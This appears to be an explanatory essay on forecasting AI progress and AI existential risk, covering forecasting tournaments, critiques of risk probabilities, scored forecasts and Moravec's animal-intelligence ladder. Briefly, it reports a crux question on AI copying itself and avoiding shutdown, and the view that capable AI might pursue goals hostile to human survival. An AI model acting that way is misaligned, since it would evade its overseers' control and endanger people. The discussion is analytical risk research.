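The best evidence on whether dates divide the two camps comes from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI, while others thought the specialists spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

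The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "sceptical" participants had each put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, a group that has since underestimated AI progress, and two were specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. Most came through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, or through the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The institute chose both groups because they disagreed, so their answers don't represent the opinions of AI researchers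 or of superforecasters in general.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views during the call. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and put questions to AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

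The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. The median answers to this and several other questions were:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first answer | 25% | 0.10% |
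| The same, final answer | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups hardly converged. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. These three said that after the release of GPT-4, governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously than the three had expected.

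Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because by the end each side could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the people who held them. For example, sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. But Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach, and some participants complained that the other side had missed their point.

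### What would have changed their minds

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk, usually by 2030. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. A good crux must be an event that could plausibly go either way and would change somebody's mind.

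The question that most reduced disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

The effect on one fairly typical pair shows how little even this question achieved. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found these abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap would grow to about 30 points. If it didn't, Blake would stay at roughly 0.2% and Yael would drop to 19.4%, leaving a gap of about 19 points. Taking their forecasts together, the chance of a "yes" was about 22%. The expected gap is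 therefore

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, put the reduction at about 5%. Most of it would come from Yael relaxing if nothing happened.

Milestones of the kind that forecasters use to date human-level AI mattered even less to participants' estimates of the risk. One question, adapted from a question about the arrival of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus, was whether a robot could assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions by 2030. The median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 25% if this happened and 20% if it didn't. The median sceptic would put it at 0.20% if it happened and 0.12% if it didn't. The median member of each group would learn nothing about the risk if AI published review articles in good journals and wrote best-selling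 apps, or if the American economy grew by 4% a year.

Each side would have learned most from its own experts. If at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters would become worried. Their median estimate would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction. A number from researchers may therefore not settle the dispute, because people may give it little weight unless they already trust those researchers.

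### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups sounded much more alike when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. It defined a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them within a thousand years, and the median sceptic 30%. They disagreed mainly about when:

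| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because medians of separate answers need not add up.)

So the camps do disagree about when AI will become powerful enough to threaten everyone. Both expected this century to bring powerful AI, which the institute defined as AI that surpasses human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the sceptics thought the power to threaten everyone would come much later. Some expected a long tail of important tasks that only people could do, as had happened with self-driving cars. Others thought robots would lag far behind, or that society would be slow to adopt the technology. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 without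 it coming into wide use, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

This disagreement is probably smaller than the gap between 2045 and 2450 suggests. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having "displaced humans" if people followed the advice of AI that truly served their interests, or gradually became AIs themselves. Participants who agreed about how capable AI would be might have answered that question very differently.

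### How much would an agreed date have removed?

If the date means the arrival of powerful AI by 2100, the two groups already agreed closely on it, with the concerned group putting the chance at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. That agreement had not removed any of their disagreement about risk. If AI can't cause an existential catastrophe until powerful AI exists, the concerned group's final estimate of 20% implies a risk of about 23% if powerful AI arrives this century (20 ÷ 0.88), and the sceptics' 0.12% implies about 0.13% (0.12 ÷ 0.90). If the sceptics had used 88% instead of 90%, their overall estimate would still have rounded to 0.12%.

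People who agree about 2100 can still disagree by decades about when powerful AI will arrive, since one might expect it in 2035 and another in 2085. The participants' forecasts of economic growth suggest that they did disagree about this. Every concerned participant gave growth above 15% by 2070 at least a 15% chance, and no sceptic gave it more than about 11%.

Answers to the same question give some idea of what would have happened if the sceptics had accepted a faster timeline. Assuming such growth occurred by 2070, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%, up from 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 26%. The gap would be no narrower in percentage points, but the concerned estimate would be about 50 times the sceptical one instead of 250 times. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, often because it would mean that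 AI had become very powerful, and eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, for instance because it would show that people could control such AI.

Agreeing on a date for human-level AI would therefore have resolved very little of these 22 people's dispute about extinction. They disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do. Concerned participants thought it would probably acquire goals that made human survival an obstacle, or irrelevant. Sceptics thought such goals were possible but no more likely than many others, and that killing everyone would be extremely hard.

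The sceptics and believers may not have needed to agree on the size of the risk either to agree on what to do. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The sceptics' median estimate for a disaster of that size was 1%, and the believers' was 32%.

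## Whether researchers can predict the date at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore both the sceptics' 1% and the believers' 32%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has good grounds for any such number. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise or a guide for companies, but object to governments using it, because governments have to justify rules to the people those rules hurt. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would hurt companies that build on those models, and the companies could reasonably ask for a better reason than a forecaster's guess.

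### The case against any number

Forecasters usually justify a probability by counting similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who are called the reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

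With a tested theory, researchers can make predictions even when they have no recorded cases to study. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. The date of human-level AI depends on inventions and political decisions, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

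That leaves the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people would not believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land, because the two subjects have too little in common. They add that a track record can hardly ever show who is right about very rare events. For example, two forecasters might both know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but one reports it exactly while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy.

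That figure is for two people forecasting different events. If they answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, most of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. No tournament has nearly that many, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have no past cases, theory or relevant record to rely on, so they are just reporting how much they worry. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

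Many forecasters reply that nobody can avoid making such estimates. A government that decides to wait ten years before starting a safety programme is acting as if the danger in those ten years were small. With the invented figures used earlier for the government and its two advisers, waiting makes sense only if human-level AI has less than a 4% chance of arriving in that time. The government's estimate affects the decision whether or not it is stated, but other people can criticise it and check it later only if it is.

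This is a good argument for writing numbers down, but writing down a guess doesn't make it accurate, and officials may trust it more when it is stated as a precise number. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked whether the policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk, which is also a forecast and no better supported than the ones they reject.

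Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' judgement may be the best evidence available, but says analysts have ways to handle uncertainty besides asking for a probability.

### From risks to dates

Narayanan and Kapoor object much less to forecasts of what AI will be able to do. They call these "more achievable and meaningful", because AI passes new milestones all the time and a forecaster can build a relevant track record. They still reject surveys that only collect researchers' numbers, and think policymakers should ignore such surveys.

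The problem of rare events mostly disappears when the question is about dates. People usually put the chance of human-level AI arriving within 25 years at something like 20% or 50%, not one in a million, and probabilities of that size can be checked. If a panel gives a 25% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about 25 should happen. If 16 or fewer happen, or 34 or more, the panel is probably badly calibrated.

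The lack of a tested theory weakens predictions of AI's arrival date almost as much as it weakens predictions of extinction. Grace and colleagues list the median years that several formal models give for human-level or economically transformative AI. A model that compares AI with the computing power of living things gives 2052, and one based on copying a human brain in software gives 2064. Two others give dates after 2100, and one based on estimating how many insights are still needed gives a date after 3000. These models are more explicit than a researcher's hunch, but their dates differ by about a thousand years.

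Forecasters also need a milestone that everyone can recognise. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus had together given a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined "intelligence parity" by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A machine can pass those exams and still be unable to do most jobs. Forecasters can check their predictions of exam results, but governments need forecasts of something much broader and vaguer.

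### Why expertise may not help

AI researchers aren't necessarily good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, even though they know far more about AI than other people do. According to the psychological research that Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used in *How We're Predicting AI*, experts tend to do well when a task repeats, when they soon find out whether they were right, and when they can split the problem into parts. A weather forecaster has most of these advantages. She can check today's forecast against tomorrow's weather, and she has thousands of chances to improve.

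Researchers who predict when human-level AI will arrive have almost none of the conditions that help experts judge well. It will arrive only once, so they can't practise, and someone who predicts 2050 may be retired before learning whether the prediction was right. They also can't easily split the problem into familiar parts, because nobody has a complete list of what AI still lacks. Armstrong and Sotala found only one clearly favourable condition: people expect predictions about AI to contain errors.

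Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between "grind", meaning steady work and money, and insight. People predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. For insight, their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They asked how anyone would even begin to estimate when it would be solved. They thought AI would be harder still to predict, because mathematicians could at least state the Riemann hypothesis, while nobody knew which insights AI needed. So someone who dates human-level AI by extending a trend in computing power has to show first that no new insight is required. Many of the forecasters Armstrong and Sotala read skipped this step.

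Experts can improve their chances of predicting the date by breaking the question up, building a model, or making checkable interim predictions. AI Impacts tried a simple version of this in its 2023 survey. It asked researchers how long they had worked in their own area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI when asked directly.

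Each researcher was at least judging a field they knew. But a field can reach human level without covering every important task. Most of the researchers also said progress had sped up during their careers. If so, 19 years would be too long for their own fields. Many had also thought little about the broader question. Only 7.6% told Grace and colleagues they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive.

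### Forecasts that were too early

The most famous early predictions were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. No computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

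These men were among the best-informed people in the world, so their mistakes are good evidence that knowing how AI works is not enough to predict when it will reach human level. But their predictions tell us little about what researchers in general believed. The computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were much more cautious, and their median estimate was 50 years.

Armstrong and Sotala had a larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, the charity Kruel asked about, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range.

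The dates varied enormously, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Predictions also clustered at a convenient distance. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. That is 34% and 39%. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern. One popular explanation for the cluster is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't embarrass them during their current career. (Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people expect AI to arrive just before they die, and found little sign of it.)

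They concluded that experts had added nothing. The data show only that experts and non-experts predicted dates a similar number of years ahead. With so few predictions, the true share in that range could easily differ between the two groups by 20 percentage points without anyone noticing. Groups that predict similar distances ahead can also differ in accuracy, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge, because a twenty-year prediction made in 1965 is wrong, while one made in 2010 may still turn out to be right. The failed predictions could not have included many long-range ones, because a prediction fails only once its date has passed.

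### Forecasts that were too late

In recent years most errors have been in the other direction. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 when 39 particular tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do them within a year if it chose to. About 250 people gave estimates for each task. Their combined forecast gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues give these waiting times for the six exceptions:

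| Task | Wait from 2023 | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the laws of a virtual world as equations | 12 years | 2035 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 years | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 years | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 years | 2045 |
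| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years | 2050 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. AI Impacts asked researchers about them again in December 2024. According to Todd, the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054, so another year of progress had not made researchers more optimistic. In September 2026, AI solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and in November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

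The forecast of 2050 was therefore about 24 years too late. But 2050 was the year by which the researchers gave a 50% chance of success, so how badly they did depends on how large a chance they gave to a much earlier date. It was probably small, since Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

In 2025, LEAP asked the easier question of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most confident quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter put it at 30% or less. The confident experts' forecasts look better, but someone who gave an 81% chance by 2040 could still have expected it to happen in 2038.

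Another example comes from outside mathematics. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to write a good history essay for a high-school class, or answer simple factual questions better than an expert with web access. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that they expected both to take years, but ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey.

### The 2022 tournament

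Some forecasts are easier to score because they concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The participants in the 2022 tournament predicted the best scores that AI would reach by the middle of 2025 on three of them. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. When the organisers scored the predictions in 2025, they reported how likely each group had thought the results that AI actually achieved:

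| Benchmark | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all three. The superforecasters did even worse on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025.

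Neither group was certain, and outcomes with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The four results are also not independent, because someone who underestimates how fast language models improve will probably be wrong about mathematics, general knowledge and reading at the same time. The four misses show that both groups misjudged the speed of progress in those three years, but they aren't four separate pieces of evidence that the forecasters lack skill.

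### A forecast that events nearly overtook

By the spring of 2026 forecasters knew they had underestimated the pace of AI progress, and they still had trouble keeping up with it. LEAP asked its panel about time horizons, which the testing organisation METR uses to measure AI. An 80% time horizon of three hours means the AI succeeds four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

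On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public had expected this much progress to take eight months, but it took less than three weeks. The result was 18 minutes from the experts' figure.

The experts' answers also imply a strange slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect an 8-hour horizon until 2030, only a little more than one doubling in the following three or four years. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Perhaps the experts thought longer tasks would be much harder for AI, or that the money for larger models would run out. They may also have answered the questions separately without comparing their answers.

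### Todd's scoring

Todd compared a wider set of forecasts, including his own, with events up to October 2026, and nearly all of them were too low. He joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but the actual figure was already 53% at the end of 2025.

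Forecasters also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July. However, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend. He often predicted something halfway between, but progress stayed fast. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so the same amount of progress that took an AI from 2% to 4% may soon take it from 10% to 20%. A forecast that it will gain another two points would be much too low. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and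 says his forecasts then improved. He expected the 80% time horizon to reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, and in October this seemed about right.

Those corrections suggest that people can learn to forecast AI, at least a year or so ahead, when they get the quick feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. But Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and 18 months is a short time. A forecaster who always predicted rapid progress would have done well in this period without any skill, but badly in the 1970s.

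### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some recent forecasts have still been too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all programming early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their own scenario with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had described. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026.

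Lifland and Kokotajlo expected extremely fast progress, but their errors went in both directions. They predicted that by the middle of 2025 the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. Their revenue forecast for OpenAI was slightly too low, at $18 billion a year instead of about $20 billion. Ordinary forecasters were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% for the end of 2025, when the result was 81%.

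Bold public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September, and counted only the Olympiad gold medal as a hit. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

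Five predictions chosen because they were high-profile can't show how accurate company leaders usually are. The grading is also debatable. The Ledger marks Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own similar prediction, that coding AI would function more like an employee in 2025, as "fairly accurate". Both grades are defensible, because nobody had said in advance how many agents would have to be working, or how much work they would have to do, for the predictions to count as correct.

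### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

No group has been the most accurate on everything. The experts beat the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and Todd also ranks them higher. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did in an earlier set of benchmark forecasts. By April 2026, the two groups in LEAP gave almost identical forecasts of time horizons for the end of the year, and the superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Arguments that assume superforecasters expect slower progress than experts may therefore be out of date.

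Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on politics and world events, where things usually change slowly and forecasters do well to assume that next year will look like this one. That habit probably made their AI forecasts less accurate. They seem to have adjusted since, but there are too few scored forecasts to be sure.

Company leaders made the most accurate of the recent forecasts that Todd examined. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. They have an unusual advantage because they see their companies' unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones.

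According to Wladawsky-Berger, these leaders predicted that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. If they were speaking in 2025 and Todd's rule applies here too, the wait could be up to three times as long as they predicted. Human-level AI would then arrive between 2026 and 2037, still well before the LEAP experts' estimate of 2050. But Todd's rule comes from predictions about the next few months. Leaders can see next year's model in the laboratory but not what will exist in 2035, so there is little reason to trust the rule over ten years.

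### What a missed milestone means for human-level AI

The errors in forecasts for milestones already reached don't show how much to correct the forecasts for later ones. Researchers in 2023 expected to wait 27 years for AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium list, and they waited about three. If they had overestimated the wait for HLMI by the same factor of nine, their 24 years would shrink to less than three, and machines would have been doing every task better and more cheaply than people since about the middle of 2026, which they have not.

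The correction fails because HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it arrives only when they master the last one. If T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ are the years in which machines master each task, then

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

When AI masters a task earlier than expected, the forecast date for HLMI changes only if that task was expected to come last. Suppose the last three tasks are expected to be proving great theorems in 2050, caring for frail patients in 2048 and wiring houses in 2040. If AI proves the theorems in 2026, the forecast moves from 2050 to 2048.

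Researchers' forecasts for HLMI are only loosely connected to their forecasts for individual tasks. AI Impacts included 18 of the same tasks in its 2016 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later, although the date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the task forecasts moved earlier by one year on average, and the HLMI forecast by 13 years. If researchers worked out the HLMI date from the task dates, the two would move together much more closely.

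Sceptics still can't dismiss the recent errors, because the errors might share a cause, such as a general habit of underestimating how fast AI improves. If so, the forecasts for nursing and wiring are probably too late as well. How far someone should move their estimate depends on whether a surprise like the Riemann proof was much more likely if human-level AI is near than if it is far off.

Nadia, an invented forecaster, thinks AI progress is equally likely to be generally fast or generally slow. She gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, which makes 35% overall. Then AI solves famous mathematical problems decades ahead of the forecasts. If she thinks this was five times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, her probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 83%, and her probability of human-level AI by 2035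 rises from 35% to 52%. If she thinks it was only 1.2 times as likely, her probability of human-level AI by 2035 rises only to 37%.

One reason to choose a low ratio is that AI may improve more slowly at work a computer can't check. A computer can check many mathematical proofs automatically, so an AI can make millions of attempts and find out at once which ones worked. Nobody can check a nurse's or a manager's decisions that way. But the forecasts for programming tests and revenue were also too low, and the $100 billion a year that customers pay is for more than proofs. Someone who had expected AI to be good at mathematics and little else should raise their estimate by more than someone who had already expected it to be useful in offices.

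## Whether animal-level intelligence makes a better question

Researchers who predict when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to learn whether they were right. A sceptic might therefore ask them a question that sounds simpler, such as when a machine will match the intelligence of a cockroach, a mouse or a dog.

Researchers should find it easier to predict when AI will match a simple animal than when it will match a person, because the first target is nearer. Other people should find the prediction easier to check, since anyone can watch what a cockroach does. Many sceptics also assume that machines will have to match simple animals before they match people. They argue that if engineers can't build a machine that matches a cockroach, nobody needs to worry yet about one that outwits humanity.

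If that assumption is right, an answer about cockroaches limits what anyone can reasonably say about people:

P(human-level AI by year t) ≤ P(cockroach-level AI by year t).

A researcher who gives machines a 30% chance of matching a cockroach by 2035 could not give human-level AI more than a 30% chance by then. But the answer sets no minimum for that chance, because machines might match cockroaches in 2030 and people in 2040, or not until 2400. To get a date for human-level AI, the sceptic also has to know how far apart the levels of animal intelligence are, and the people who have proposed such levels disagree about that.

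### Moravec's ladder

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, matched each rung to an amount of computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). (An instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers.) He started with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well enough to compare it with a computer.

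As Moravec explained in *Rise of the Robots* in 1999, the retina covers about a million small regions of the image, and in each it detects an edge or a movement about ten times a second. He knew from his work on robot vision that efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

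The retina's processing circuits weigh about 0.02 grams. A human brain weighs about 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much, which gives 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million. A typical personal computer in 1999 needed to become about a million times more powerful to reach that level. This takes 20 doublings, or 30 to 40 years if each takes 18 months to two years.

An updated version of the article from 2008, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, has higher figures for two of the animals but the same dates:

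| Animal | MIPS, 1999 version | MIPS, 2008 version | When robots would reach this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10 | 10 | Already reached |
| Guppy | 1,000 | 10,000 | Before about 2010 |
| Lizard | 5,000 | 20,000 | 2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 100,000 | Between 2010 and 2040 |
| Monkey | 5 million | 5 million | Between 2010 and 2040 |
| Human | 100 million | 100 million | 2040 |

Moravec had revised his estimate of the human brain's computing power before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he counted the brain's switching operations and got a trillion a second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be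 much larger than retinal ones, and got 100 trillion.

These changes matter less than they seem to, because computing power grows so fast. If it doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by only a little more than three years. A much bigger problem with Moravec's method is that robots with enough computing power didn't behave like the animals. He expected the lizard-level robots of 2010 to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. By 2008 a few desktop computers could do 50,000 MIPS, more than enough for a lizard on his figures, but nobody built such a robot. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. In mid-2026 he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around just about any American home.

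Moravec said it would count against his theory if robots with enough computing power to match an animal's whole brain still lacked one of its skills. Brains would then have some ability that computers lacked, and researchers would have to find out what it was. A single high-end AI chip now does more than 100 trillion simple operations a second, which was his estimate for a person. So by his own standard something is missing well below the human level, although it may only be better software, training data or mechanical hands. His adviser John McCarthy had suspected something similar in the 1970s. He joked that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", but thought existing computers were already fast enough.

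### Kaku's and Brooks's ladders

The physicist Michio Kaku has used animals to argue that dangerous AI is far away. In the late 1990s he wrote in The Independent's *Technological Notes* that the rover then exploring Mars was less intelligent than a normal cockroach, which knows how to flee from a person in the kitchen. If a Martian swatted the rover, he said, the rover would take hours to work out that the Martian's tentacle was not a rock. The comparison was slightly unfair, since the rover was not designed to flee.

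Kaku gave a longer sequence of animal levels in 2018. According to Creighton, in *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*, Kaku expected robots to become as smart as a mouse, then a rat, a cat, a dog and a monkey. He thought they might become dangerous at the monkey level, near the end of the century. He gave no dates for the earlier levels and no test for any of them, so nobody can check his forecast until late in the century.

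Brooks's predictions are easier to check. In 2018 he predicted that an AI at the level of a mouse would come no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He expected no robot before 2050 to understand the existence of humans as a six-year-old does. He reviews his predictions every January and plans to continue until 2050. But "no earlier than 2048" is a lower bound, not a median, so it would still be correct if the dog-level robot never arrived.

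Brooks and Moravec also mean different things by "mouse". Moravec's mouse-level robot would learn from success and failure. Brooks wants an AI with "an ongoing existence", in which no two days are the same. An AI could meet either description without meeting the other, so nobody can interpret a researcher's forecast of "mouse-level by 2035" without asking what the researcher meant.

### Moravec's paradox

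AI has not developed in the order that all these ladders assume, with machines matching one animal after another before they match people. AI agents do programming jobs that take skilled people a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades, yet no robot moves around a strange house as well as a cat. AI might still not match a cockroach, so a sceptic who waits for that before paying attention could overlook what AI can already do.

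Moravec himself noticed the pattern behind this, now known as Moravec's paradox. Computers easily do many things that people find hard, such as long calculations, but struggle with things people do without thinking, such as recognising a chair and walking round it. Moravec's explanation was that for hundreds of millions of years, animals that couldn't find food or spot a predator died, so animal brains evolved to be extremely good at recognition and navigation. Arithmetic made no difference to survival, so people do it with brain circuits that evolved for other purposes. Moravec estimated that a person uses hundreds of billions of neurons for minutes to do a sum that a few hundred properly connected neurons could do in milliseconds.

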